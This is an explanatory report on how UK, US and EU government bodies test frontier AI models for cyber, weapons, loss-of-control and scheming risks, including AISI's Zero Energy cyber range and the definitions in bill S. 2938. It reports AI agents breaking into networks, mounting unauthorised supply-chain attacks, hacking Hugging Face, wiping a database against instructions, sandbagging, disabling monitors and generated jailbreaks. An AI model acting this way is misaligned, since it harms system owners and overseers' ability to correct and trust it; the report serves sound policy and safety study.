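# How governments test AI models for loss of control, weapons potential, infrastructure threats and scheming

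## What government AI testing is and who does it

In government AI testing, public bodies examine the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models) for a small number of severe dangers, such as help with making weapons or loss of human control. Much of the testing takes place before the developer releases the model. It began in Britain in 2023, and the United States, the European Union and several other countries now do similar work.

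The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. On 1 December 2026, it published the results of tests in which OpenAI's models tried to break into the network. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had been released about two weeks earlier. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI confirmed AISI had tested a pre-release version.

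Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. The network had three separately administered groups of Windows machines. AISI gave it the protections a careful firm would have, including single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines to block malicious activity. The model started on a machine with network access and a standard kit of hacking tools, but no login. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research group's built-in administrator account, which would give it control of that group's Windows machines. AISI told the model only this goal and, unlike in earlier tests of this type, did not plant a route for it to find.

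GPT-6.2 Astra passed the cybersecurity test in all 12 attempts. The fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took about 15 hours and cost about $168. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, passed more slowly in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never passed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

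AISI itself described most of the limits of this result. It had switched off the models' safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse), and no human defenders watched the network. A wrongly configured router also let the models fake connections from inside and skip the outer machines, which made the start easier than AISI had intended. But a bigger budget or a human steering the model might have improved the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, called the result a significant step up but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The comparison between models seems more reliable than the absolute result, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and failed every time.

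### Agents

Zero Energy tested agents, as do most tests in this field. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal and descriptions of some tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. This loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget, whereas a chatbot waits for a new question after each answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) without human intervention. While working, the model tried out ideas about how the network's defences worked and repaired or built its own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

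Agents make testing harder, partly because their scores depend on how long the tester lets them run. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes both its measured ability and how fast frontier AI appears to improve, so a low score may only mean that the tester set the limit too low.

Checking only the end result can also mislead testers. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the example of an agent that books a flight in the Associated Press's November 2026 report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Older methods would check only whether the right booking exists at the end. An agent can pass that check and still have made a serious mistake on the way, which the tester finds only by going through every step. Kapoor added that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task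 this simple.

### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation, such as Zero Energy, aims to find the upper limit of what a model can do. The tester openly asks the model to do a dangerous task, removes its safeguards and gives it a fair chance to succeed. Even so, AISI described its Zero Energy results as a minimum. A common type of capability test is much simpler and quicker: it puts hundreds of questions to a model and scores the answers automatically.

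A propensity evaluation measures how often a model does something that it has the opportunity to do but that nobody asked for. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which agents could mount an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers must avoid hinting at the behaviour, because the result would then show only that the model follows hints.

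Safeguard evaluations measure how well the protections around a model withstand deliberate misuse, with the tester acting as the attacker. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's defences across a wide range of requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

Results from one kind of test cannot replace results from another. OpenAI told reporters that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter protections against risky cyber requests. That may well be true, but Zero Energy offers no evidence about this because AISI ran the test with the protections off. Even a perfect safeguard score would not show that a model is safe. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the company's filters. Safeguards against bad users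 also do little about an agent that oversteps while doing an innocent task.

### Why a government would run its own tests

Developers also test their models, often for the same dangers, and there are hundreds of public benchmarks. A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Anyone can run it on any model they have access to, so it is useful for comparing models. But a developer can train on published tasks, deliberately or not, and it would be irresponsible to publish questions on how to make a nerve agent. A developer's own test can use private tasks and an unreleased model, but the company chooses the method, has a launch date to meet, and decides how much of the result anyone else sees.

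The case for a government role goes back to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded AISI. Its central claims were that developers' safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency", and that only governments can run evaluations on national-security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a state's weapons specialists may know which step of making a weapon defeats most people who attempt it, but they cannot tell a company, whose biologists can only guess. The government also argued that outsiders could not verify what companies reported about their own models, and that ministers could not make sensible policy on a technology they did not understand.

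Secrecy is a strong reason for governments to run weapons tests themselves, but a rather weaker one for other tests. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company, and much of the knowledge of how to break into a Windows network is commercially available. In that case, the state mostly adds independence and direct access to people who can act on the results. The Prime Minister had the Zero Energy findings before the public did.

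Three years after the complaint about standards, Kapoor's remark about agents suggests that governments have no settled method either. A newer objection concerns the independent evaluation firms that large companies now promote to vet their safety practices. Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asked in the AP report what role that leaves for government testing. A fair reply is that the companies can limit those firms' access or drop them at will. The same is partly true of governments that rely on voluntary access, as Britain's does.

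AISI's founding paper defined evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties, and ruled out reading them as pass or fail. AISI would not designate any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its mission was to "minimise surprise". Zero Energy had a mixed result by that measure, because it surprised AISI but did so in a simulation.

### AISI

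The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, put £100 million into it, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the minister in charge, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

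AISI sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no power to demand a model or block a release, so it depends on companies to let it see unreleased models. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding functions, the minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect, but it can be uncertain. In June 2026, a minister told the Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). That September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep their next models from AISI, but by December AISI was publishing results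 on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI is the largest body of its kind covered here. It put its funding in 2026 at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, up from a little over 30 two years before. It also has priority access to the government's supercomputers. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP did not say what period the money covers, so it is hard to add to the yearly figure.

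### CAISSI

The US Department of Commerce announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week as the British one, and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that normally works on measurement. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

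The United States keeps its weapons expertise outside NIST, so in November 2024 the institute set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department matters most for nuclear questions because its laboratories design the country's warheads. The British founding paper had raised the problem of how to use secret knowledge in testing a commercial product, and TRAINS was the American answer to it.

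CAISI evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and plays a part in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Its work with companies was voluntary when it began under President Biden. CAISI and AISI jointly tested an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, together in July 2026.

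The centre is very small for the job it has. AP put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which is consistent with AISI's own figure of roughly $87 million. The centre had no permanent director in November 2026, and its officials had begun to report informally to the White House.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Unlike AISI, the Office is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that refuses information or access risks a fine of up to €15 million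 or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A single unit, A3, handles the most capable models. It had no permanent head for its first year and a half, and had 37 officials when the powers took effect, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which drew on reporting by Politico. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* says instead that the Office is adding 38 people, who may be the same team counted differently.

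The Office first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent companies formal requests for information, some of them about model security and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers fall short, it can evaluate a model itself. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, claimed in 2026 that only the United States had the same access to unreleased frontier models as Britain, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the Office lacked that early access despite having the strongest legal powers of the three bodies.

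### The international network

Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no authority over companies or its own members. Members compare methods and sometimes run the same tests in parallel. In July 2025, for example, they tested AI agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. When they met in Seoul again in July 2026, they were still working out what counts as good practice in an evaluation.

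## Choosing which failures to test

AI failures range from a chatbot inventing court cases to a model helping someone start an epidemic. No institute has the staff to test for everything, so someone has to decide which failures to look for. Four programmes have published their choices. AISI chose its priorities using stated criteria, two American senators wrote a list into a bill, a group of independent experts led the drafting of a list for the European Commission, and President Trump set a much narrower aim by executive order.

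### AISI's criteria

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which seems to date from 2025, gives three main factors for choosing what to study. The institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI especially worsens, and work that a government-backed research organisation can do best.

Two hypothetical cases show how the factors work. A misspelt scam email can cost someone their savings, but criminals can write one without AI or with an old, free model, so a government would learn very little from testing the newest model for this. Every factor favours testing whether an agent can find unknown flaws in the software running a power grid. The damage could be national, only the strongest models could find such flaws, and the state's security agencies know better than anyone which systems are exposed.

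AISI does not say how much weight each factor carries, so an outsider cannot work out why one risk made the list and another did not. It also keeps part of its methods and aims secret. The result was six areas of work:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific ability that could help with medicine or with chemical and biological weapons
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, where AISI puts both loss of control and scheming
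- societal resilience, meaning how well the country copes as AI spreads through it
- human influence, meaning manipulation and persuasion

AISI's security programme includes human influence partly because AISI sees it as a step towards loss of control. A system that people are trying to shut down might have to persuade someone to help it. In one AISI study, a player acting as a detective chats with a second player to work out their gender, and the second player either tells the truth or lies. An AI system can take either role, which lets AISI test how well it reads people and how well it misleads them.

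AISI expects to revise the list as it hears from the rest of government and the security services. When it wrote the agenda, it was already looking at ways to help combat child sexual abuse material.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would test advanced models and collect data on how likely each one is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list of incidents covers:

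- loss of control
- weaponisation by a foreign adversary, a terrorist group or another enemy of the United States
- threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- scheming
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets

Attempts count as well as completed incidents.

The sponsors have not published criteria like AISI's, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they said at the time. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* quotes Hawley on national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal on threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither senator mentions scheming in those quotes. Both stressed civil liberties and labour, the parts of the list that testers know least how to test.

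The bill covers developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). They would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, weights and training data, and details of how it was built. No one could release such a model without meeting these duties. The fine for a breach would be at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

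The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to start the programme. Its testers would run classified evaluations, attack the models at least as skilfully as real jailbreakers are likely to, and give each developer a formal report. Where feasible, they would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, then an update each year. The department would also have to draw up options, which the bill says could include nationalisation, in case superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control) seemed likely. The bill provides no money for the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

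The bill is milder than the fine suggests, because it does not require models to pass the tests. The ban on release applies only to companies that refuse to take part or to hand over material. A company that cooperated fully could release a model that did terribly in every test, and the government would have to rely on other laws to stop it. A bad report might still make the company hesitate, particularly if Congress had seen the findings.

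### Where the bill stands

S. 2938 has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who chairs one of that committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her influence might get the committee to consider the bill, but warned that industry opposition could still stop it. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action.

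The sponsors tried again after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in mid-September that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that separate bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled by the end of September.

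By then Hawley was also promoting a plan to make companies liable for damage done by agents they had designed recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Liability would work alongside testing, but it would mostly apply after something had gone wrong.

If both chambers don't pass S. 2938 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but their 56 to 44 Senate majority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) will be short of the 60 votes that most bills need. President Trump could also veto anything that passes. He has bristled at anything that might hold back the AI industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

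Congress may pass a rival bill instead of S. 2938. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, covers several. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or release if it presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". S. 2938 gives no one the power to stop a model. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed a testing process led by NIST instead of the Energy Department.

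### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are doing so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the Code must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
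- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning a model's ability to carry out or assist attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also draw up their own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. The Code lists these broad types in one appendix and the four priorities in another. A company can therefore conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights, but it cannot leave cyber offence out of its assessment.

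Under the Code, the company does most of the testing. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur, evaluates the model, estimates the risk, and decides by its own stated criteria whether the risk is acceptable. It then decides whether to go ahead. The company must send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces these commitments.

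According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters "seesawed" on what counted as a systemic risk, and the first drafts also listed infringements of fundamental rights. The final version left these off the list of four, but companies must still consider them in the broader category.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mainly about protecting computer networks, and it directs agencies to benchmark only advanced cyber ability. It introduces the term "covered frontier model" for a model that reaches a certain level of that ability.

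The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and set a threshold for the designation. A developer may then ask the government whether a model, including one still under development, reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

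Nothing in this process stops a release. Developers can decline to take part, and the order expressly rules out using the process to create a licence or permit for new models. The designation is partly a way of getting powerful models to defenders early, because a model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for a hospital or a bank. This helps explain why the order covers only cyber ability. Its purpose was to get networks repaired, and testing whether a model schemes would have done little to help with that.

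The term remains vague to anyone outside the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that narrow criteria or reluctant developers could leave gaps. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

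The narrow scope has also drawn criticism from people who broadly like the order. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman argued that the designation should also take account of weapons-related abilities and of how much a model can speed up research on its own. Otherwise, he warned, the government might not see other dangers until they had arrived. He is probably right about the benchmark, but the order does not stop the US testing centre from examining models for weapons risks in other ways, such as through its taskforce with the Energy Department.

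### The four lists compared

The programmes group the failures in different ways. This table puts them under common headings.

| | AISI | S. 2938 | EU Code | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Yes, within dual-use science | Yes, as weaponisation by an adversary | Yes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | No |
| Cyber-attacks and infrastructure | Yes, as cyber misuse | Yes, as threats to critical infrastructure | Yes, as cyber offence | Yes, cyber ability only |
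| Loss of control | Yes, within autonomous systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheming | Yes, within autonomous systems | Yes, as a separate item | Not a separate item | No |
| Manipulation of people | Yes, as human influence | No | Yes | No |
| Crime in general | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wider harm to society | Yes, as societal resilience | Yes: civil liberties, competition and labour markets | Only in the broader category | No |
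| Who tests | AISI | Department of Energy | The developer, with the AI Office able to check | Federal security agencies |
| Must companies take part? | No | Yes, if it becomes law | The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding | No |

Cyber-attack is the only danger on all four lists. Weapons and loss of control each appear on three. Only the American senators listed scheming separately, although AISI does a lot of work on it under another heading.

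Similar labels can also refer to different risks. The order measures whether a model is good at hacking. The senators' item is about whether infrastructure keeps working, which could fail because an attacker used AI or because a utility relied on an AI system that made a mistake. A cyber benchmark would miss the second kind of failure.

### Why these failures come first

The usual argument for starting with weapons, infrastructure, loss of control and scheming is that the damage could be enormous. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises the bill for directing tests at these four failures, which it calls "most likely to produce civilizational catastrophe". MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, so the paper reflects a more alarming view of AI than most officials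 hold. But one can accept a weaker form of the argument. An epidemic or a long national blackout would be terrible even if civilisation survived it, and would meet AISI's criterion of severe and widespread harm.

Scheming belongs on the list because it can make the other tests misleading. Severity alone would not justify including it, since a model that hides its abilities has not yet hurt anyone. But a model that deliberately did badly on a weapons test would look safe, and its developer might release it without the protections it needed. AISI gives this as its reason for working on sandbagging, the term for deliberate underperformance.

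Another reason to test for some failures is that they are hard or impossible to undo. AISI's researchers study whether models would try to escape human control permanently, and by definition nobody could correct a permanent escape. They also note that once a developer publishes a model's weights, many safeguards become largely infeasible. If the model is later found to be good at designing pathogens, the developer cannot withdraw it. This argument supports testing before release and is strongest for weapons and loss of control. It is weaker for infrastructure, where engineers can usually restore the power and patch the flaw, although people may die in the meantime.

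By the same reasoning, testing just before release may be too late. MIRI's author criticised S. 2938 for not requiring disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally, because a dangerous system would be dangerous inside the company too. The bill is less clear on this than he suggests. Its ban applies only to release, but its duty to take part applies to every covered developer, including one that has taken steps to begin a training run. Rosen and O'Brien make a similar point about Order 14409. O'Brien notes that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them.

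The UK government tests national-security risks itself because it has secret knowledge. That reason also supports the classified tests in both American programmes, but it is a weaker reason for governments to test for scheming. Most research on whether models deceive their operators is public, and AISI's agenda invites outside researchers to join in. A university or a nonprofit could also keep its test scenarios private.

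Finally, some senators argue that developers have too little reason to look for these failures properly. In their September letter, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Associated Press that the heads of large technology companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. Hawley predicted that companies would be more careful about how they train their agents if they knew they would have to pay for the damage.

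If Hawley is right, liability might be enough on its own for moderate damage, such as a hospital losing its computers for a day, because a company can compensate the hospital. But no company could pay for a pandemic. Once the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns, liability gives it no further reason to be careful as the damage grows. A lawsuit also needs a surviving court system and a clear culprit. The case for government testing is therefore strongest for the worst outcomes.

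However, several of the companies' leaders called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down, and six chief executives signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external auditors. The senators could still be right, because a company that tests for longer than its rivals loses time to them. Its managers may sincerely want stricter rules for everyone while cutting corners themselves.

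### How good the evidence is

The public evidence is best for cyber-attacks. AISI's Zero Energy result and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents both show that models can break into real or realistic systems without a person guiding each step. Neither shows that a model can bring down a power grid, which involves unfamiliar industrial equipment as well as ordinary computers.

For loss of control, the Hugging Face attack is evidence that agents can do serious things their developer did not want. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether agents could wreak havoc on computer systems, which seems fair. But people found out about the attack and could respond to it, so it is much weaker evidence that a system could permanently escape correction.

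The evidence on scheming is more preliminary. AISI wrote in its agenda that recent frontier models had shown "early signs" of abilities related to sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. A model may be able to sandbag without ever doing so, so a programme needs different tests for the ability and for the tendency to use it.

Tests for weapons potential are the hardest for outsiders to judge, because AISI leaves its work on dual-use science out of the agenda and the bill's weapons tests would be classified. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it means the public has to take the most serious claims largely on trust.

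### Objections to the priorities

One complaint is that these programmes neglect people whom AI is already harming. Many voters have more ordinary concerns about AI. In a November 2026 exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The firm expects the next Congress's priorities to include workers' welfare and civil rights alongside frontier safety. Hawley himself said in September that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and that he would rather discuss holding companies responsible than "all of this talk about the end of the world".

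One reply is that testing before release is the wrong tool for many of these harms. If a bank's lending software discriminates, a regulator can examine the bank's decisions, and the bank can change the software. Britain leaves most such cases to existing regulators so that AISI can concentrate on dangers that a regulator might discover too late. This division of labour is reasonable, but it works only if the regulators have the money and skill to do their part. AISI's list is also less exotic than the complaint implies, since it includes ordinary crime.

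Others object that the worst failures are speculative. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also thought it strange for industry leaders to call for rules that might bankrupt them.

He is right that nobody has observed such a takeover, and estimates of its likelihood are guesses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, but no test produced that figure. This uncertainty seems a better argument against confident predictions than against testing. Testers can check whether a model could escape without believing that it will try. S. 2938 would have officials collect data on how likely incidents are, which is worth doing if the existing estimates are guesses. A test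 costs little compared with the harm it might reveal, although a programme that spent everything on remote dangers would still be a mistake.

The objection also applies to some failures on the list more than others. AI agents have carried out cyber-attacks. Trump's administration ordered a classified benchmark for cyber ability three months before he dismissed the talk of takeover. Even a government that rejects the most extreme fears can therefore see a reason to test for some of these failures.

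Another objection is that the lists change with politics. The first drafts of the EU Code listed risks to fundamental rights as systemic, but the final version did not. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in US policy from AI safety, such as getting models to reflect human values, to security against threats such as cyber-attacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI stressed safety, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, although the dangers had hardly changed in between.

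In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, the EU Code's drafters describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the work on safety and security, which partly defends their choice of risks. Programmes in three political systems also chose much the same core of weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who write these lists read the same research and many of them talk to the same few companies. If they all overlooked a danger, it would be missing from every list.

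Even loose written criteria help, because critics can use them to show that a government has dropped a risk that still meets them. How a programme can change its list also matters. AISI can revise its priorities at any time. Under S. 2938, Congress would have to amend the law to add a type of incident, and would also have to approve any new definition of the models the programme covers. This protects the list from a hostile administration, but it could leave testers with an outdated one.

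Programmes may also favour whatever is easy to measure. Cyber tests are easy to score because a computer can check whether the model got the password. When AISI wrote its agenda, it had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations and a benchmark of 50 tasks on whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Its tests for criminal misuse were much more limited. They put a written request to the model once, and another model graded whether the answer gave substantial help, gave little help or refused. AISI acknowledged that this measured only whether models complied. It did not show whether the answer would help a criminal more than an internet search would.

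Beginning with tests that work is sensible, and cyber-attacks would deserve attention even if they were hard to score. But officials may start to treat the available tests as a complete list of what could go wrong. A model could pass every cyber test and still be very good at manipulating people. The simplest precaution is for a programme to publish, alongside its results, the risks it considers serious but cannot yet test.

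### Civil liberties and labour markets

Two items on the senators' list, the erosion of civil liberties and of healthy labour markets, would belong in that column. There is no established way to test a model for either before its release. S. 2938 would still require officials to collect data on the likelihood of such incidents for each advanced model.

A model's effect on labour markets depends mostly on things outside the model. Suppose testers find that a new model can do 80% of a bookkeeper's tasks. Employers might dismiss bookkeepers or give them more clients, depending on the model's price, the demand for bookkeeping, how quickly firms adopt the technology and what rival models can do. Even after jobs had disappeared, economists would struggle to say which developer's model was responsible. A test of job skills would be useful as an early warning, but it could not give the probability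 that the bill calls for.

Threats to civil liberties are slightly easier to test. Testers could ask a model to pick out political dissidents from a set of messages, and record how often it refuses and how accurate it is when it complies. This would measure what the model can contribute to surveillance, but the threat to liberty would also depend on who was using it and under what laws. Police may use the same ability under a court's supervision in one country and to arrest protesters in another.

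As part of its work on societal resilience, AISI lists changes in the labour market among the possible threats to economic stability. It plans to study them by tracking how people and businesses use AI, and through interviews and case studies. This research can begin only once people are using the models. Findings of this kind could also inform the plan that S. 2938 would require the Energy Secretary to give Congress, which would have to cover threats to civil liberties and competition, including in labour markets.

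## Turning a named failure into something that can be measured

To measure loss of control or scheming, testers need a rule for deciding whether it happened in a given test. If S. 2938 became law, the Energy Department's testers would have to start from the bill's definitions.

### The definitions in S. 2938

The U.S. Senate text defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

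- acts against its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond the scope that people intended
- pursues different goals from the ones they intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

Scheming is behaviour meant "to deceive human designers or operators". It includes hiding true capabilities and objectives, and trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

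If a company tells its chatbot to answer in plain paragraphs and it produces a bulleted list, the chatbot has gone against an instruction and broken a rule, so it meets the first two parts of the loss-of-control definition. Only the last part mentions harm. A court might take the word "otherwise" in that part to mean that the first six kinds of behaviour must be harmful too, but a tester scoring thousands of runs could not rely on that reading.

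An agent that exceeds its permissions is more worrying. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might find a colleague's password in an old file and use it to change a live database. Testers would want to catch this because the agent has broken a rule and gone beyond its intended scope, but the bill puts it in the same category as the bulleted list. If the agent openly reports what it did, it has not schemed.

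A model that deliberately fails a biology test is hiding an ability, which the bill counts as scheming. If its developers had told it to do its best, it has also disobeyed an instruction, so the same behaviour is a loss of control.

The definition is too broad to produce a useful score. If a model breaks a formatting rule in 200 of 1,000 runs, exceeds its permissions in another ten and disables its monitoring software in one more, its loss-of-control rate is 21.1%. Fixing only the formatting would lower the rate to 1.1%, but the model would be just as dangerous.

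Loss of control and scheming also overlap. Subverting oversight or shutdown is a loss of control, and attempting to do so is a form of scheming, but the bill also counts attempted loss of control as an incident. An agent that secretly disables its monitor would therefore appear in both sets of data. Testers could disagree about whether an agent that openly refuses to shut down has schemed, because it deceives nobody, yet the bill lists subverting shutdown as a way of deceiving people.

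A broad definition does less harm in this bill than it would in a criminal law. A company would not be breaking the law if its chatbot used bullet points, and the breadth makes officials less likely to ignore a new kind of failure. But the Energy Department would have to write narrower definitions before it could compare two models.

### Narrower definitions of loss of control

The EU Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, uses a much stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, uses nearly the same definition.

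*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the EU's definition with the report's. One of its examples is a coding agent that wiped a live database after its user had told it not to change anything. This fits the EU definition because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not fit the report's because people easily regained control. The EU definition might also cover the chatbot with the bulleted list, so it only partly solves the problem.

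Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed three grades instead. "Deviation" causes limited harm, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They capped deviation at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapting a US government threshold for national emergencies. This cap would separate the bulleted list from a catastrophe, but a tester watching an agent in a simulated network cannot observe economic damage. The grades also rest on little evidence. The team reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars, and it used the same dollar estimate to measure both how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop.

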